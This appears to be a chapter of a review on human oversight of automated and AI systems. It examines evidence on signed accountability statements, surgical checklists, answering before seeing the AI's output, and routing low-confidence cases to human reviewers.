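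Professionals may also respond less than students do. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation bias*, tried to make airline pilots more accountable during simulated flights, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots already answer for every flight, so one more demand for accountability may add little, and the same could be true of a doctor who signs dozens of documents a day.

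Wilkins cites a 1999 review by Lerner and Tetlock, which found that accountability helps most when people learn of it before deciding and don't know what their audience thinks. Signed statements often fail the second condition because reviewers usually know whether their manager likes the AI system. If the manager does, following the system is the easiest decision to defend. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla likewise warn in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that anticipating someone else's preferences can make decisions worse.

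Having to explain a decision doesn't always improve it, either. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) found that having to justify their judgments changed people's confidence but not their accuracy or strategy.

### Reasons that go into the patient's record

The strongest evidence for written reasons comes from a trial about antibiotic prescribing for colds and similar infections that antibiotics don't help. *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (Meeker, Linder and colleagues, 2016) reports the trial, which included 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles.

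In some practices, chosen at random, clinicians who ordered an antibiotic for such an infection were prompted to type a reason. They saw a notice that the reason would appear as a note in the patient's record, and that the note would read "no justification given" if they left the box empty. If they cancelled the order, the note disappeared.

Over 18 months, the share of these visits that ended with an antibiotic prescription fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in practices with the prompt and from 24.1% to 13.1% in control practices. More than half of the fall would therefore probably have happened without the prompt, which reduced prescribing by about seven additional percentage points. Monthly emails comparing clinicians with their best-performing colleagues reduced prescribing by about five points without requiring anyone to write anything.

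The prompt's effect faded after the trial. A follow-up by Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017) reported that prescribing in those practices rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the year after the prompts stopped, close to the control practices' 11.8%. The clinicians had apparently responded to the prompts without changing their habits for good.

These prompts worked much better than the override menus in the hospital studies. One likely reason is that colleagues and patients could read the note. Another is that the prompt was nearly always right, since antibiotics are rarely justified for the infections in question. Cancelling the order also took less effort than explaining it in writing.

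The clinicians already knew that antibiotics don't cure colds, and the students in the flight experiments could see the right answer on their gauges. Having to answer for their decisions seems to help people act on what they know or can easily look up. But it may only make reviewers slower or more anxious if they can't tell which of an AI system's outputs are wrong. A confidence score could help by showing them where to look, but none of these experiments combined a score with a duty to give reasons.

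### Which decisions need a reason

The antibiotic trial required a reason for the choice that was usually wrong, but organisations can also require one for disagreeing with the software. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases), which recommends the next step in a case to officials. The Guardian reported in November 2024, from documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International, that officials who reject a recommendation must write an explanation, while those who accept it only have to click a button. The Home Office says the tool follows fixed rules and is not AI, and that a person remains responsible for every decision.

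The reported design doesn't prove that officials accept bad recommendations, but a simple calculation shows how strong the incentive could be. Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, v what a right decision is worth to them, and k the effort of writing a reason, with v and k both measured in minutes of work. Suppose exactly one of accepting and rejecting is right. Accepting is then worth (1 − q) × v to the reviewer, and rejecting is worth q × v − k. Rejecting is the better choice for them only if

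q > 1/2 + k / (2v)

If only rejections require an explanation, a right decision is worth ten minutes of effort, and an explanation takes three, reviewers will reject a recommendation only when they think it is at least 65% likely to be wrong. They will therefore accept one they think is 60% likely to be wrong. The threshold would be 50% if both choices required an explanation and 35% if only acceptance did.

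A busy reviewer who thinks a right decision is worth only three minutes of their time would never reject anything under the one-sided rule, because the threshold would reach 100%. So the rule most affects reviewers with the least time or motivation, who are also the most likely to over-rely on the software.

There are legitimate reasons to require written reasons only for rejections. Rejections are usually rarer, so explaining them takes less work, and developers can use the explanations to improve the system. An organisation may also worry that officials will reject sound recommendations out of prejudice. Requiring reasons for every acceptance would waste effort if 97% of outputs are right, and reviewers would probably soon paste in the same sentence each time. An organisation could instead require reasons for accepting only those outputs that carry an uncertainty flag. This would take less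 work and focus it on outputs that are more likely to be wrong, as long as the flags are good at identifying mistakes.

### Sixty thousand denials in a month

A signed statement can also cover far more cases than the signer could have examined. In *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an article by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) described a system at the American health insurer Cigna that compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the insurer would pay for. When the two didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign off denials in batches. They reported that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, and that one doctor denied about 60,000 in a month.

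Sixty thousand denials take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but would take 5,000 hours at five minutes each, or about a month of full-time work for 31 doctors. Even if the matching was accurate, the signatures could hardly have added any medical judgment about individual patients.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was a simple code-matching tool that used no AI, sped up payment for routine procedures, and denied nobody care because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. Some sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead. The ruling does not settle whether their allegations are true.

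Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a simple condition for when real review is possible. If V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewers' total time, then

V × L ≤ C

When V × L is larger than C, reviewers have to skip some cases or spend less time on each. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application search less and grant more and weaker patents. If the volume keeps growing, hiring only delays the problem. At 30% growth a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays it by about 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6). Naito hasn't calibrated the model on real institutions, but a signature takes a second however long the review should take, so reviewers can keep signing off on every case even when they don't have time to review them all properly.

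### Certificates in court filings

Lawyers who file a document in an American federal court already certify, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal and factual claims. In *Mata v. Avianca*, one lawyer used ChatGPT to research a brief and another signed it without reading the cases it cited. Several of the cases didn't exist. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

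Some judges responded by requiring a more specific certificate. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, required lawyers to certify either that they would not use generative AI to draft filings or that a person would check anything it drafted against a reliable legal source. A federal appeals court in New Orleans proposed a similar rule in 2023 but decided against it in 2024.

A certificate like Starr's has advantages over a general promise to take responsibility. It specifies what the lawyer must do, and it warns lawyers who may not know that a language model can invent a case. The opposing side also has a strong motive to look up each citation and can do it in minutes, so a false certificate is likely to be discovered.

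There seems to be no good comparison of courts with and without these certificates, so it is unknown whether they have reduced false citations. False citations have continued. By late 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred cases worldwide that involved material invented by AI. But the count can't show what would have happened without certificates, because lawyers' use of AI was growing quickly over the same period and the database contains only the cases that someone noticed. Courts that have had a problem with false citations may also be more likely to require certificates, which would make certificates look less effective than they are.

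The continuing cases show that signatures, fines and a motivated opponent together don't stop the problem. Scientific publishing has a similar problem, although researchers put their names on what they submit. Naito cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two major computing conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented.

### What European law requires

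The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who do so must be able to:

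- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the output, or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

Article 14 doesn't mention signatures or set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that reviewers must catch. A company could therefore install a stop button, train its reviewers and record their approvals without finding out whether they notice mistakes. That might not meet the article's requirement that systems be "effectively overseen", but the article contains no number that regulators could test this against.

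The duty concerning automation bias is a kind of reminder, and a later experiment gives it some support. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000), training about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but did not help them notice events the automated aid had missed. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law places the duty mainly on the supplier, although bias also depends on how the system is designed and where people use it. It also argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce.

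Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their face or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. This requirement doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under European or national law, so it may not cover police use of face recognition.

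Two signatures also help less than they seem to if both people make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias and Errors*, pairs working together were as likely as people working alone to follow wrong instructions and to miss events. Separate checks might work better because neither person can leave the work to the other, but both could still make the same mistake because they would be looking at the same blurry photograph and the same similar-looking face.

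None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a law passed in July 2026 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already fall under safety law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

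### Who takes the blame

Laws of this kind may require something that people can't do. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies on how officials should oversee algorithms. Green found that the policies depend on people being able to judge an algorithm's output and correct its errors, but most of the research suggests that people do this badly. The policies can then do harm by making it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms and to blame the official overseeing them when something goes wrong.

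Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German institute ZEW, similarly complains in the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people stop worrying about an AI system once they hear that a human looks over its decisions.

Green's conclusion may be too general, since some people do correct algorithms. Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did, but they had the family's records and the authority to disagree, which many reviewers lack. A policy that requires "human oversight" without specifying these conditions covers both these workers and an insurance doctor who signs off on denials in batches.

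Signatures may be worth having even if they don't improve decisions, because someone harmed by a decision needs to know who can explain and correct it. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) complain in *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies, that organisations often use language models without a named person who is accountable, a record of how an output was produced or a way to get it corrected. A signed statement can supply the name and part of the record. Records can also be used against the organisation that keeps them. Reporters could calculate the 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna only because the company had logged its doctors' work.

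The objection is that the named person may have had no real control. Naito cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone protects the passengers by absorbing the force of a crash, and the reviewer protects the company and its software by absorbing the blame. A doctor with 60,000 claims to sign can't refuse responsibility for them without refusing the job, and an investigation that stops at the doctor's name will miss the manager who set the workload.

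Whether it is fair to blame the signer depends on facts such as how long they had, what they could see and what would have happened if they had said no. The signature doesn't record these facts, but an organisation could record them next to the name. It could also require a manager to sign a statement that the reviewer had enough time and was free to reject the output, so that the person who controls those conditions is also responsible.

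Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee it as proposed. The public could then review the plan and reject it. An agency that relied on signed statements would have to show that staff who sign them catch more of the algorithm's errors than staff who don't.

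## Checklists and judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer can sign off on a whole review without having done most of the work. A checklist, which the reviewer marks step by step, might make steps harder to skip. The best evidence on this comes from surgery, where researchers have compared what staff recorded with what they did, and have also tracked patient outcomes.

### The surgical safety checklist

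The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The operating team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room, and confirms aloud details such as the patient's identity and allergies. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested it at eight hospitals in eight countries, comparing 3,733 patients who had surgery before the hospitals adopted the checklist with 3,955 who had surgery afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share of patients with complications from 11.0% to 7.0%.

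Along with the checklist, each hospital had a local leader and training for staff, and three of them changed where patients received antibiotics. Across all eight, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 56% to 83%, which may explain part of the fall in infections. But at one hospital, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though staff took all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced. Better conversation within the team may have caused this drop, or it may have been something unrelated to the checklist.

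Many health systems adopted the checklist quickly. In Ontario, the health ministry made hospitals publish how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and both changes could be due to chance. From July 2010, the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

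### Why Ontario saw so little change

One explanation is that hospitals recorded the checklist more often than they used it properly. In an editorial published with the study, patient safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted the reported figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*. Ontario also didn't require formal team training.

Urbach and colleagues describe a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Patients whose teams fully completed it had 77% lower odds of dying than patients before its introduction. Patients whose teams completed only part of it, or none, did no better than before. The difference may not be due to the checklist alone, because teams may skip steps in emergencies, when patients are more likely to die anyway.

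A commentary published by Longwoods, co-written by someone who had helped introduce the checklist across Canada, objected to the methods and conclusions of the study by Urbach and colleagues. Three months is a short time for staff to change their habits, and administrative data can miss complications. But Urbach and colleagues found similar results over longer periods, and administrative data rarely miss deaths. Both their study and the favourable one by Haynes and colleagues are weakened by comparing patients before and after the checklist was introduced without a control group.

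The true effect may also be smaller than the first study suggested. Staff at the eight hospitals knew that researchers were watching, and hospitals that see an improvement are more likely to publish it. When Urbach and colleagues wrote, no randomised trial had shown a benefit. Their data are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of death to a 3% rise, which rules out the near-halving in the first study but not a smaller benefit. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths among the 106,370 patients in the later period.

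All three explanations may be partly right, and the hospitals' reports of 98% completion can't settle which matters most.

### Recorded and actual completion

In *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025) filmed 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital to compare the checklist records with what staff did. A nurse there ticks off 28 items on a computer, and the researchers counted an item as done if someone said it aloud at the right time.

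| Stage | Items ticked in the record | Items done on video |
|---|---|---|
| Before the anaesthetic | 80% | 40% |
| Before the first cut | 95% | 47% |
| Before the patient leaves | 92% | 57% |
| All stages | 89% | 47% |

On average, nurses ticked about 12 more items per operation than the team said aloud. In at least six operations, the record showed a final check that never took place. The pause before the first cut, which covers eight items, typically lasted about 40 seconds.

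A nurse can check an allergy without saying anything, so the video probably undercounts the checks. But the checklist works partly by letting the whole team hear each answer, and a silent check doesn't do that. Staff had also agreed to the filming, so they may have been more careful than usual. The study covers a single operating room, but observers of 854 operations at ten Colorado hospitals also found that teams did not follow the checklist fully, even though the hospitals reported that it was standard practice (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015, *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*).

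### What a checklist for AI output would need

Many items on surgical checklists are steps that staff know how to do but may forget, such as giving an antibiotic, so a reminder can help. A reviewer who approves a wrong AI output may instead have done so because it looked right, and a box labelled "I have checked this for errors" gives them no new reason to doubt it.

A checklist item is more likely to change a decision if the reviewer has to look at the case to answer it. Suppose an AI system's summary of a patient's record gives a drug dose as 50 mg, but the dose in the record is 5 mg. A reviewer can tick "dose checked" without opening the record. If the reviewer has to enter the dose from the record instead, they have to find it, and the software can compare the two numbers before accepting the summary.

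| Needs only a tick | Needs an answer from the case |
|---|---|
| Sources checked | Which sentence in the source supports this claim? |
| Dose checked | What dose does the patient's record give, and on what date? |
| Command reviewed | Which files will this command delete? |

An auditor can later compare these answers with the file, but can learn almost nothing from a ticked box. Reviewers can still type nonsense, as doctors did when hospital software required a reason for overriding an alert, so someone has to check at least a sample of the answers.

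Checking the AI's answer also has to be reasonably easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem. A form that asks for a supporting sentence would therefore probably work better if it linked to the right page of the source.

Reviewers using a checklist are also unlikely to catch errors it doesn't cover. Suppose 100 outputs each contain an error, the checklist covers 60 of those errors, and reviewers notice 80% of the errors they actually check for. They will catch about 43 errors if they carry out 89% of the checks, the figure in the Copenhagen records, but about 23 if they carry out 47%, the figure from the video. An organisation that relied on its records would think the checklist was almost twice as effective as it was.

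Experiments that give people a checklist for AI output and count the errors they catch seem rare. In the closest recent one, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people did writing tasks with an AI. Before reviewing the AI's draft, some of them had to answer short questions about the plan behind it. One set asked them to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, and another asked how the result would change if a key step were different.

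The questions about assumptions did the most to reduce over-reliance, and they didn't increase mental effort. Asking both sets seemed no better, and may have been worse. Yet users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful. An organisation that chose its checklist items by asking staff which ones they found useful might therefore keep the less effective ones.

Developers also give checklists to language models that grade other models' answers. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists don't always improve the grading, and that even unhelpful items often resembled ones written by people. Human reviewers may respond differently, but the result is a reason to test items even when they look sensible.

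### Making people answer first

An organisation can also hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has given their own. Psychologists call steps like this cognitive forcing because they interrupt quick, habitual judgment and push people to think. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals.

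In the two simple designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. One of these also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs made people do one of the following:

- click a button if they wanted to see the suggestion
- answer alone, then see the suggestion and decide whether to change their answer
- wait 30 seconds for the suggestion.

The table shows how people did at choosing which ingredient to remove.

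| | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| Right answers on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs clearly helped people when the AI was wrong, but people using them still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy was about the same with the forcing designs as with the simple ones. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show that answering first works better than a delay. The confidence message made no significant difference either, though its usefulness would depend on how often it appeared beside a wrong suggestion.

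People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the simple ones (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted the forcing designs slightly less and were slightly less keen to use them, but these differences could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people generally did best with the designs they liked and trusted less.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants in half by how much they enjoy demanding thought, to see who benefited. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% in the half who enjoy it more. In the other half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. But both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient, so the evidence that forcing widens the gap between them is fairly weak.

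The benefit doesn't extend to every task. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who get less enjoyment from hard thinking.

### Diagnosing skin disease before or after the AI

A larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), directly tested the effect of judging before seeing the AI's answer. In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether moles were melanomas, and 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs. Each person assessed 12 images. Some answered alone and then again with the AI's help. Others answered with the AI's help and then reconsidered with its answer hidden. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026.

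*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia DBMI, the lead author's department, reports that physicians were noticeably more likely to defer to the AI's suggestion when they saw it first. The researchers called participants "deferential" if they gave no right answers on the images the AI got wrong. Among the public, the share of deferential people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when they saw the AI's answer first, but the difference was not significant after adjusting for other factors. The largest rise among physicians was 19 percentage points, in those who also read an explanation written by a language model.

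The 19-point rise among physicians is weaker evidence than it sounds. The study divided 153 physicians among eight combinations of order and display, or about 19 in each, so the rise represents about four people. The measure also counts physicians who found the images hard. Most physicians saw only two or three images that the AI got wrong. On their own, physicians gave the right diagnosis only 11.5% of the time, so they would miss two images in a row 78% of the time without seeing any AI advice.

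The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. Any effect was probably smaller than three percentage points for the public, but it could have been as large as nine for physicians. However, everyone in the study judged each image twice. At work, a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first usually decides only once, so the second look may have hidden some of the harm of seeing the AI's answer first.

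The study also shows that answering first doesn't prevent over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, members of the public who had already answered alone became 14.6 points less accurate after seeing its prediction and confidence score, and 21.1 points less accurate if they also read a language model's explanation. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) gives the same figures for the published version. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 8.6 points without the explanation and 13.4 points with it. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images, so average accuracy across all the displays still rose from 69.7% to 75.8%.

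Physicians' accuracy hardly fell when the AI was wrong, but it started at 11.5% and so could not have fallen far. Xu and colleagues attribute the small drop to the physicians' expertise. That may be partly true, since medical students doing the same task relied on the AI more.

### What answering first costs

The most obvious drawback of judging a case before seeing the AI's answer is that it takes longer. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes to judge a case alone and another minute to compare the result with the AI's, but only two minutes to check the AI's answer directly. For 1,000 cases, judging first takes 100 hours and checking takes about 33. A hospital might accept the extra time for cancer scans, but on routine work it removes much of the reason for using AI.

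A reviewer can't produce their own complete version of a long report or a large piece of code. They could still record their judgment on the most important part before seeing the AI's answer, such as the main conclusion or the files they expect an agent to delete. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a similar idea for diagnosis, where the user gives a hypothesis before the AI points out other conditions to consider.

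Another drawback is that people may stick to an answer once they have given it. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment already gave the AI's evidence too little weight, and recording a first answer could make reviewers like them even more reluctant to change their minds. This would increase under-reliance when the AI is the better judge.

The figures from the meal experiment suggest that forcing has this effect. People did better when the AI was wrong but no better overall, so they probably did worse when it was right. The averages imply that their accuracy on those questions fell from about 72% to about 67%. If a is the AI's accuracy, x the rise in people's accuracy when the AI is wrong, and y the fall when it is right, then

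change in overall accuracy = (1 − a) × x − a × y

With a = 0.75, x = 19 points and y = 5 points, overall accuracy rises by 1 point. If the AI were right 97% of the time and people reacted in the same way, accuracy would fall by about 4 points. Forcing would then be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong output did at least eight or nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. People would probably reject fewer right answers from such a reliable system, but y would have to fall below about 0.6 points for accuracy to improve.

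Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. This would also save time, but it requires a good way to predict which cases those are.

Even where answering first doesn't improve decisions, it gives an organisation the independent answers it needs to measure over-reliance and under-reliance in ordinary work. The organisation can also find out whether reviewers are treating the step as a formality, because if they enter anything just to see the AI's answer quickly, their first answers will be much less accurate than their work without AI.

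## Choosing which cases people review, and testing whether they review them

Review is slow when people judge every case before seeing the AI's answer, so an organisation may prefer to send them only some cases. In routing, software compares each output's confidence score with a threshold, accepts the outputs above it and sends the rest to a person. The reviewer doesn't have to notice the score, understand it or weigh it correctly, because the software has already acted on it.

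Routing can save a lot of time. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) describes wildlife cameras in the Serengeti, where most photographs show no animal because heat or wind set off the camera. If an AI removes the empty photographs and people check only the 1% it is least sure about, they need at most about 3 hours a month instead of 302.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

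Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave in late 2023 and early 2024. Specially trained raters had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker, built on the now outdated model Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, chose quotations as evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

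The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. The 475 people the researchers recruited online were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy, better than either alone.

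The gain follows from simple arithmetic:

gain in accuracy = share of cases routed × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those cases)

Here the gain is 14.6% × 10.8 points, or about 1.6 points. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, which few organisations could afford. In a later round, individual raters got 67.3% of the 280 sentences right, so a single reviewer per sentence would have added only about 1 point.

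Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably overstates the gain a little. A range of other thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on choosing exactly 0.62.

### What to show the reviewer of a routed case

The AI's work may still help the reviewer when its verdict is unreliable. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences for three of the groups.

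| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure is not in the paper but follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Raters who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73.3%, and theirs was the only display that made raters significantly more accurate than working without help. Search results alone made little difference, perhaps because raters had to find the useful passages themselves.

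Some groups also saw the AI's confidence, as a percentage with a label such as "low". The researchers told them to read it as the chance that the AI's verdict was right. It was never above about 62% on these sentences, so it should have discouraged people from relying on the verdict. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict and confidence did significantly worse than unaided raters, by roughly nine points in the fitted model.

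The experiment can't show how much of this drop the confidence score caused, because the score always appeared beside a verdict. People who saw the verdict alone did not do significantly worse than unaided raters, but the difference between the displays with and without the score may be due to chance. Adding the score to the fullest display made little difference, and over-reliance was, if anything, slightly lower with it. The safest conclusion is that a low score did not keep people from being misled by a wrong verdict on the same screen.

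In a further test, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still over-relied on it, even though they could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right.

Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw only the evidence. Using their majority vote on the routed sentences raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of the improvement over 89.3% may come from practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

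Results from a final round suggest that practice changes how much a display helps. Unaided raters got 74.1% of the low-confidence sentences right individually, and routing those sentences to them and taking their majority vote gave 90.3% accuracy overall. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with verdict, reasoning and confidence, lowered individual accuracy on these sentences to 70.0%. An organisation that tests a display on new staff may need to test it again a year later.

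### What routing needs

Routing works only if the AI is wrong more often on cases with low scores, a property called discrimination. Calibration matters less, because an organisation can use past cases to choose a threshold even if every score is too high. But without past cases it has to assume the scores are accurate, and a threshold that worked on old cases may fail on new ones.

In Yorke's public-services study, the rule was to send any answer scoring below 0.99 to a person, and how well it worked depended on the scores the model produced. In the standard set-up, the rule flagged 36.0% of the answers. The rest agreed with the human coders 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all answers, so the rule found many of the doubtful ones. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the rule flagged about 11 of 1,200 answers, so even a perfect reviewer could have corrected at most about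 11 of the roughly 378 that disagreed with the coders.

Yorke also analysed 37 British and European policy documents on the use of AI in public services. The documents call for competent reviewers and meaningful oversight, but they don't consistently require organisations to report how their choice of set-up affects which outputs reviewers see. An organisation could therefore follow much of the guidance and employ excellent reviewers, even if those reviewers saw almost none of the errors.

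Routing cases to people also improves accuracy only if they do better than the AI on those cases. If the fact-checking AI had judged 75% of its low-confidence sentences correctly, sending them to people who judged 71.3% correctly would have lowered overall accuracy by about half a percentage point. With a newer model, there might be few cases on which ordinary raters do better.

The most serious weakness is that nobody checks the AI's confident errors. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply that the AI got about 236 sentences wrong, and only about 111 of those were among the 280 it was unsure of. The other 125 would have gone through without review.

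An organisation can estimate how common such errors are by also sending people a random sample of the confident outputs. In this study, a sample of 200 would have contained about 15 errors. Reviewing the sample can't correct the errors outside it, but it can reveal that the threshold is too low or that the AI has become less reliable.

### Letting the AI decide when the person is unsure

Cases can also go the other way, from an uncertain person to the AI. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, tested this on past breast scans with four junior radiologists, who read 300 cases each. The radiologists gave an opinion, saw the AI's findings and could then revise their opinion. The researchers then calculated what would have happened if the AI had decided every case that a radiologist marked as uncertain.

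Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom the radiologists correctly cleared, rose to 91.1%, from 83.6% or 87.3% depending on how the researchers scored uncertain readings. (The paper's abstract lists the 91.1% under a different method, but its results table and discussion list it under this one.) The effect on cancer detection is less clear. The share of cancers the radiologists found rose to 70.5%, from 54.8% or 67.3% depending on the scoring. The smaller rise could be chance, and the radiologists had already reached 70.5% after seeing the AI's findings.

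So the main benefit was probably fewer false alarms. The study had only four readers, all with less experience than many screening radiologists, and 20% of the cases were cancers, far more than in real screening. The method also depends on radiologists knowing when they are likely to be wrong, because the AI never decides a case on which a radiologist is confidently mistaken.

Agarwal and colleagues likewise favoured giving most cases to either the AI or a radiologist working alone.

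### Telling people that the AI deferred

Reviewers may judge a case differently if they know the AI passed it to them because it was unsure, though estimates of what routing would achieve usually assume that they don't. Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 people and 80 photographs that their AI was unsure about, chosen so that the AI's answer was correct for half of them.

People were right 58.4% of the time when they saw only the photograph, and 61.9% when a message also said that the AI had deferred. Bondi and colleagues think the message made people concentrate harder. Showing the AI's prediction lowered accuracy overall. On photographs the AI got wrong, people who saw its prediction without the deferral message were right only 41.9% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The researchers doubt that these exact effects would hold for other tasks, and a later study in medicine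 supports their caution.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 hospital clinicians to treat patients who were short of breath. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, any combination of these or none. The AI gave a separate score for each condition. One group of clinicians saw all the scores. For the other group, the software withheld every wrong prediction and a few right ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The table covers decisions about the conditions whose predictions the software would withhold.

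| | Right decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld, with message | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the wrong predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. They may have taken the deferral message to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, or concentrated on the conditions that had a visible score. Before starting, they had all ticked a statement that a deferral was not an opinion either way, so this may be another case where requiring people to acknowledge a statement didn't ensure that they understood it.

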